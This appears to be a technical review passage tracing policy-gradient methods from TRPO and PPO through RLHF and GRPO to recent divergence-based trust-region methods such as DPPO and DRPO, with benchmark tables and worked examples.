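In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) argued that TRPO and its successor PPO owe their success more to accurate value estimates than to the trust region. They attributed this accuracy to extra updates of the value network. A plain policy gradient program usually updates its value network once per batch, at the same time as its policy. TRPO programs update the two separately, and Wang and colleagues counted between 5 and 80 value network updates per batch in the default settings of four popular software libraries.

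To test this, they trained a plain policy gradient on five simulated robots, with five seeds each. The policy received one update per batch of 2,048 steps, while the value network received between 1 and 100. With 50 or more value updates, the method matched PPO on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah and beat it on Ant and Humanoid. Its value estimates became more accurate as its scores rose. On three of the robots, they reported these averages:

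| Task | Simulated steps | Plain policy gradient | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 million | 2,602 | 1,965 |
| Walker | 5 million | 3,458 | 2,528 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 4,929 | 4,489 |

This is good evidence that a method can do well on these tasks without an explicit trust region. But the wins on Ant and Humanoid were partly due to PPO's default of 320 policy updates per batch. When Wang and colleagues reduced this to 8, PPO did much better on both.

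The experiment also provides little evidence on whether policy update size matters, because the plain method's updates were already small. On Hopper, the plain method's single update per batch kept the probability ratios within the range that PPO aims for, while PPO's updates regularly went outside it. Wang and colleagues also found that large learning rates harmed the plain method. So a method may not need a formal limit if its updates are already small, but it still needs to avoid large ones.

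Wang and colleagues inferred the benefit for TRPO from the library defaults and did not run the algorithm. Their explanation also cannot account for the original comparison with the natural gradient, because Schulman and colleagues described no learned value network in that work and both methods scored actions by the rewards that followed.

The amount of data may help explain why the two results differ. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares PPO with GRPO, which has no learned value function, in more than 1,200 training runs, including some on control tasks. PPO generally does better when batches are small, but GRPO often matches or overtakes it when they are large. The original hopper and walker experiments used 1 million steps per update, nearly 500 times as many as Wang and colleagues used. With that much data, a method can average out much of the noise that a value function would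 otherwise remove.

Other studies support parts of both explanations. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) reports that commonly used value networks reduce noise in the gradient, but far less than the true value function would. Better value estimates could therefore bring the kind of improvement Wang and colleagues found. In support of the other explanation, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports that PPO's objective beat the alternatives, including the plain policy gradient, on four of five tasks. That comparison varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, but not the number of value updates per policy update, which Wang and colleagues changed to get their improvement.

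All of these comparisons are noisier than their averages suggest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports that two sets of five TRPO runs on HalfCheetah had significantly different averages (p = 0.0016), even though only the random seeds differed. A modest gap between five-run averages is therefore weak evidence, but a failure to walk at all, as with the natural gradient in 2015, is harder to attribute to chance.

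### Simple policies and random search

Other researchers questioned how hard the tasks were. Rajeswaran and colleagues replaced the neural network with a linear policy, which sets each joint's torque to a weighted sum of the robot's measurements plus random noise. They also tried a slightly richer policy that first passes the measurements through fixed random sine functions. With the noise switched off after training, the richer policy beat published scores for TRPO-trained networks on five of six tasks. The linear policy was competitive on most, scoring 3,651 on Hopper against the network's 3,668.

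These results show that the tasks did not need neural networks, but they are not evidence against limiting how much the policy changes in each update. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their policies with natural gradient steps and used a KL limit to set the step length, which is close to TRPO without the line search. They had first tried REINFORCE and found it very sensitive to the step size.

They also found that policies trained in the standard way were brittle. A walker that moved well from its usual starting position fell over after a small push and couldn't get up. Training from a wider range of starting positions made the policies more robust, which is broadly consistent with Kakade and Langford's argument for varied restarts.

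Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, went further and used no policy gradient at all. Their method adds a random change to a linear policy's parameters, tries both the change and its opposite, and moves towards whichever earned more. They compared the number of simulated steps it needed to reach a set reward with published figures for TRPO:

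| Task | Random search | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 60,000 | 4.59 million |
| Hopper | 2.00 million | 4.56 million |
| HalfCheetah | 586,000 | 5.00 million |
| Walker2d | 8.14 million | 4.81 million |

Random search was faster on three of the four tasks, even though CEM and CMA, which also rely on random variations, had done poorly in 2015. The comparison somewhat favors random search, because Mania and colleagues tuned it for each task on the same three seeds they used for the reported results. With 100 new seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d.

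Mania and colleagues also found that the simulated humanoid could earn a high reward without walking. It receives 5 points for each time step in which it doesn't fall, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000 points. Random search tended to produce policies that stood still until the researchers removed this bonus during training.

Their method adjusts the length of its steps automatically, though it has no trust region. It divides each step by the standard deviation of the rewards just collected. That standard deviation grew sharply as the humanoid improved, so without the division, the steps at the 300th update would have been about a thousand times larger than those at the start.

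## How did TRPO lead to PPO and to RLHF?

Two years after TRPO, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed a simpler replacement, PPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They said TRPO was relatively complicated and did not work with networks that contain noise or share parameters between the policy and the value function. They wanted TRPO's reliability from ordinary gradient steps, without the conjugate gradient calculation.

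The noise usually comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each pass. The action probabilities then vary between passes even when the parameters stay the same, which makes it hard to measure how much an update has changed the policy. Shared parameters cause trouble because TRPO's Fisher matrix measures only changes in the policy's behaviour, so it doesn't limit changes to parameters that affect only the value estimates.

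### Clipping the probability ratio

PPO drops the KL constraint and builds a limit into the surrogate objective instead. If r is the probability ratio of a sampled action and A its estimated advantage, PPO maximises

L = average over the batch of min[ r × A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A ]

With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the clip function turns any ratio below 0.8 into 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 into 1.2.

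Suppose the toy robot, with p = 0.05, pushes hard while steady. The advantage is 1.425, so raising p increases this sample's term in the objective. At p = 0.06 the ratio is 1.2 and the term has risen from 1.425 to 1.71. At p = 0.087, the furthest TRPO would go, the ratio is 1.74 and the unclipped term would be 2.48, but the clipped term is still 1.71. PPO uses the smaller of the two, so raising p beyond 0.06 doesn't increase this sample's term.

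A hard push while leaning has an advantage of −9.5. Lowering p to 0.04 reduces the ratio to 0.8 and raises the term from −9.5 to −7.6, but lowering p further doesn't raise the term any more. If p instead rises to 0.087, the term falls to −16.5, because the minimum is now the unclipped value. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move the policy too far in a direction that appears to improve it, while keeping the full penalty for changes that appear to make it worse.

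When all the robot's samples occur in their expected proportions, the clipped objective is highest at p = 0.06, where the KL divergence is about 0.0009, less than a tenth of TRPO's limit of 0.01.

PPO usually makes several passes over each batch, taking many small gradient steps, whereas TRPO takes one large step. This gets more out of the data, but the policy moves further from the one that collected the batch with every step. Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting this movement on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million timesteps per run. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1:

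| Objective | Average score, by setting |
|---|---|
| Clipping | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Neither | −0.39 |

The weight of the adaptive penalty doubles after an update whose KL divergence is more than 1.5 times a target, and halves when the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. The best clipping setting was ε = 0.2.

These results are good evidence that repeated passes need some limit, although the average score without one was negative because of a very bad result on one task, HalfCheetah. They are weaker evidence for clipping in particular, because changing ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the average score by 0.12, more than the 0.08 gap between the best clipping setting and the best KL penalty.

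PPO also beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all of the robot tasks. The comparison on 49 Atari games did not include TRPO. PPO had the highest average reward during training in 30 games, but ACER, a more complicated method, had the best final performance in 28.

### How much did clipping matter?

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues investigated why PPO outperformed TRPO. They found nine details in OpenAI's PPO code that the corresponding TRPO code lacked. The PPO code rescaled and clipped the rewards, normalised and clipped the robot's measurements, gradually lowered the learning rate, limited changes in the value estimates and capped the size of the gradients. It also used particular starting weights and a particular activation function. Most of these details could be added to any policy gradient method.

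To separate the details from the algorithms, they compared PPO and TRPO with two variants. PPO-M keeps the clipping but leaves out the nine details, and TRPO+ adds such details to TRPO. Each score below comes from at least 80 trained policies, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] | 806 [785–827] |
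| PPO-M | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 674 [656–695] |
| TRPO | 2,791 [2,709–2,873] | 2,043 [1,948–2,136] | 586 [576–596] |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 [2,976–3,126] | 2,466 [2,381–2,549] | 1,030 [979–1,083] |

Adding the implementation details raised PPO's scores by 17% to 20% and TRPO's by 9% to 76%. Without them, switching from TRPO to PPO changed the scores by −2% to 15%. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the details mattered more than the choice between TRPO's step and PPO's.

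The choice of step still made some difference. With the details added, PPO did better on Walker2d and TRPO+ did much better on Humanoid. But TRPO+ had a tuning advantage, because the researchers searched for its best set of details and gave PPO the fixed set from OpenAI's code. They also varied TRPO+'s KL limit during training.

They also tested PPO without clipping, again searching for the best details. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, higher than PPO-M on all three. This seems to conflict with the score of −0.39 in the original comparison. Learning rates may explain the difference. Those chosen for the unclipped version were 5 to 7.5 times lower than full PPO's, so its updates were probably small even without clipping.

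Clipping also doesn't keep the ratio within its limits. On Humanoid, the largest ratios under PPO consistently exceeded 1.2, although the average KL stayed small. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping and can overshoot. Once a sample's ratio has gone too far in the favoured direction, its gradient is zero, so the sample does nothing to pull the policy back.

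### From robots to language models

Atari games provide a score that can serve as the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a reward function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from people's judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip they preferred. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained a policy to maximise the predicted reward.

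"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used TRPO for simulated robots and A2C for Atari games. The researchers wanted algorithms that could cope with a reward model that kept changing as new human judgements came in. They adjusted only one TRPO setting, a bonus for randomness, because they thought the trust region might not keep the policy exploring enough when the reward changed.

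With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight robot tasks, though each human-feedback result came from a single run. The researchers also trained the hopper to do backflips using 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. On Atari, they used 5,500 comparisons per game, and results were more mixed.

Christiano and colleagues also found that the comparisons had to continue throughout training. When they collected them only at the beginning, the policy moved into situations that the reward model had not learned to evaluate. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

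Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using PPO instead of TRPO. A language model is already a policy, in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). On two tasks that asked for a particular style, a model trained with 5,000 human comparisons wrote continuations that people preferred over the original model's 86% to 88% of the time.

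Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Yet people usually preferred its summaries to those written by humans. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some judges had looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy.

OpenAI then used PPO to train InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human-written examples, fitted a reward model to people's rankings of its replies, and then used PPO to raise the predicted reward. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

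TRPO's Fisher-vector products and line search would be awkward and computationally demanding on models of this size, which is a likelier reason for this choice of PPO than the original complaints about dropout and shared networks. Those complaints probably had little to do with it, because Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy without dropout, and InstructGPT's value network was separate from its policy.

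### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Both language-model projects combined PPO with a second limit on change. If x is the prompt, y the reply and r(x, y) the reward model's score, the policy π is trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here ρ is the reference model, a fixed copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference.

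The RLHF penalty differs from a trust region because its reference model never changes. PPO's clipping compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, so the point of comparison changes with every batch. Hundreds of small updates can therefore add up to a very different model. The RLHF penalty depends on the total distance from the starting model, however slowly the policy moved away from it.

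The penalty also changes which policy is best. Ziegler and colleagues give the optimal policy as proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r/β). Suppose only two replies are possible, with reference probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer one scores one point higher. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives the rarer reply a probability of about 45%. With a trust region alone, the policy could keep changing until it always gave that reply.

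Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy's text similar to the text they had trained the reward model on, which addresses the problem Christiano and colleagues saw on Pong. The penalty also kept the output varied and coherent. On one style task, they adjusted β to hold the total KL at 10 for continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.4 per token. That is about 40 times the average KL that TRPO allowed in a single update in 2015, but it covers all of training.

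InstructGPT used a clipping range of ε = 0.2 and a reference penalty of β = 0.02. With this β, a reply ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses only 0.046 reward points.

Many later systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO keeps PPO-style clipping but has no learned value function. Instead, the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others'. Removing the value network saves a lot of memory, because it is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO can also keep the reference penalty, which its standard form puts directly in the training objective, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

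### The return to explicit divergence limits

A robot that picks between two pushes has no very rare actions unless its policy is nearly certain. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of them improbable, and the probability ratio is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two tokens:

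| Change in probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO's response at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | clips |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.808 | 0.19 | does not clip |

PPO blocks the small change and permits one that is 19 times larger. TRPO's original KL limit of 0.01 would permit the small change and block the larger one. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the KL is about 0.0095 for the small change and about 0.18 for the larger one.

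Qi and colleagues' Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) replaces the ratio test with a limit on total variation or KL divergence. Calculating the full divergence over the vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version measures only the change in the sampled token's probability. If the change exceeds a threshold δ and the update would increase it further, DPPO ignores that token. A version that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

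They also adapted TRPO's theory, which breaks down at the discount factor of 1 that language-model training normally uses. For replies of at most T tokens,

improvement ≥ surrogate gain − 2ξT(T−1) × (maximum total variation)²

where ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The length T plays the part that 1/(1−γ) played in the original bound, and the result is similarly strict. The surrogate gain can be at most 2ξT times the maximum total variation, so the bound can guarantee improvement only when that variation is below 1/(T−1), or about 0.001 for a reply of 1,000 tokens.

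A second bound subtracts 4ξ times the expected total variation, summed over the reply. This penalty grows more slowly with the reply's length, but the surrogate gain is at most half the penalty, so the bound can only limit the possible loss, not guarantee improvement. DPPO therefore resembles TRPO in that it takes its measure of change from the theory and sets a practical limit by experiment.

The experiments support such a limit. In one test, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region eventually collapsed, even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to a perfect score.

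Part of the difficulty was that language-model training often uses one program to generate text and another to calculate gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text even with identical parameters. DPPO training stayed stable when the researchers measured change from the probabilities used to generate the text, but collapsed when they used recalculated probabilities instead.

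They traced the instability to at most 0.5% of updates, which came from replies with negative advantages and cut the probability of a sampled token by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates stabilised an otherwise unconstrained method. In a separate test, removing the clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made GRPO learn substantially faster, which supports the complaint that PPO restricts rare tokens too much.

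In five larger experiments, on models with up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and scored higher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. It also reached higher predicted rewards than GRPO in two RLHF experiments.

Other groups also found that PPO's clipping limits rare tokens too tightly, but they set different limits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, convert a limit on KL or another divergence into a separate clipping range for each token, and report consistent gains over GRPO on mathematics with three models. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, use an approximation to KL that lets the ratio differ from 1 by up to √(δ/p), where p is the token's old probability. With their example value of δ = 0.02, a token at 0.0001 could rise only to about 0.0015, so their method would still clip the rise to 0.01 that Qi and colleagues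 consider harmless.

A June 2026 paper that shares four authors with the DPPO work keeps its measure of change but revises how to enforce it. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, point out that DPPO, like PPO, merely ignores a token that has moved too far. Their method, DRPO, multiplies each token's gradient by

1 ∓ (change in the token's probability) / δ

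with a minus sign if the update would move the token further from its old probability and a plus sign if it would bring it back. The push away from the old policy weakens as the change approaches δ, then reverses beyond it. (The paper gives a threshold of 12.5 for its experiments. Since a probability cannot change by more than 1, that value would never reverse an update under this formula, so it may be on a different scale.)

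In all six settings that Yao and colleagues tested, DRPO matched or beat the accuracy of the best competing method, while DPPO often learned more slowly. They also tested the plain surrogate with no trust region. It did well in some settings, and clipping or a hard cut-off sometimes made results worse there. But in three of the six settings, its performance dropped during training. On a 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.
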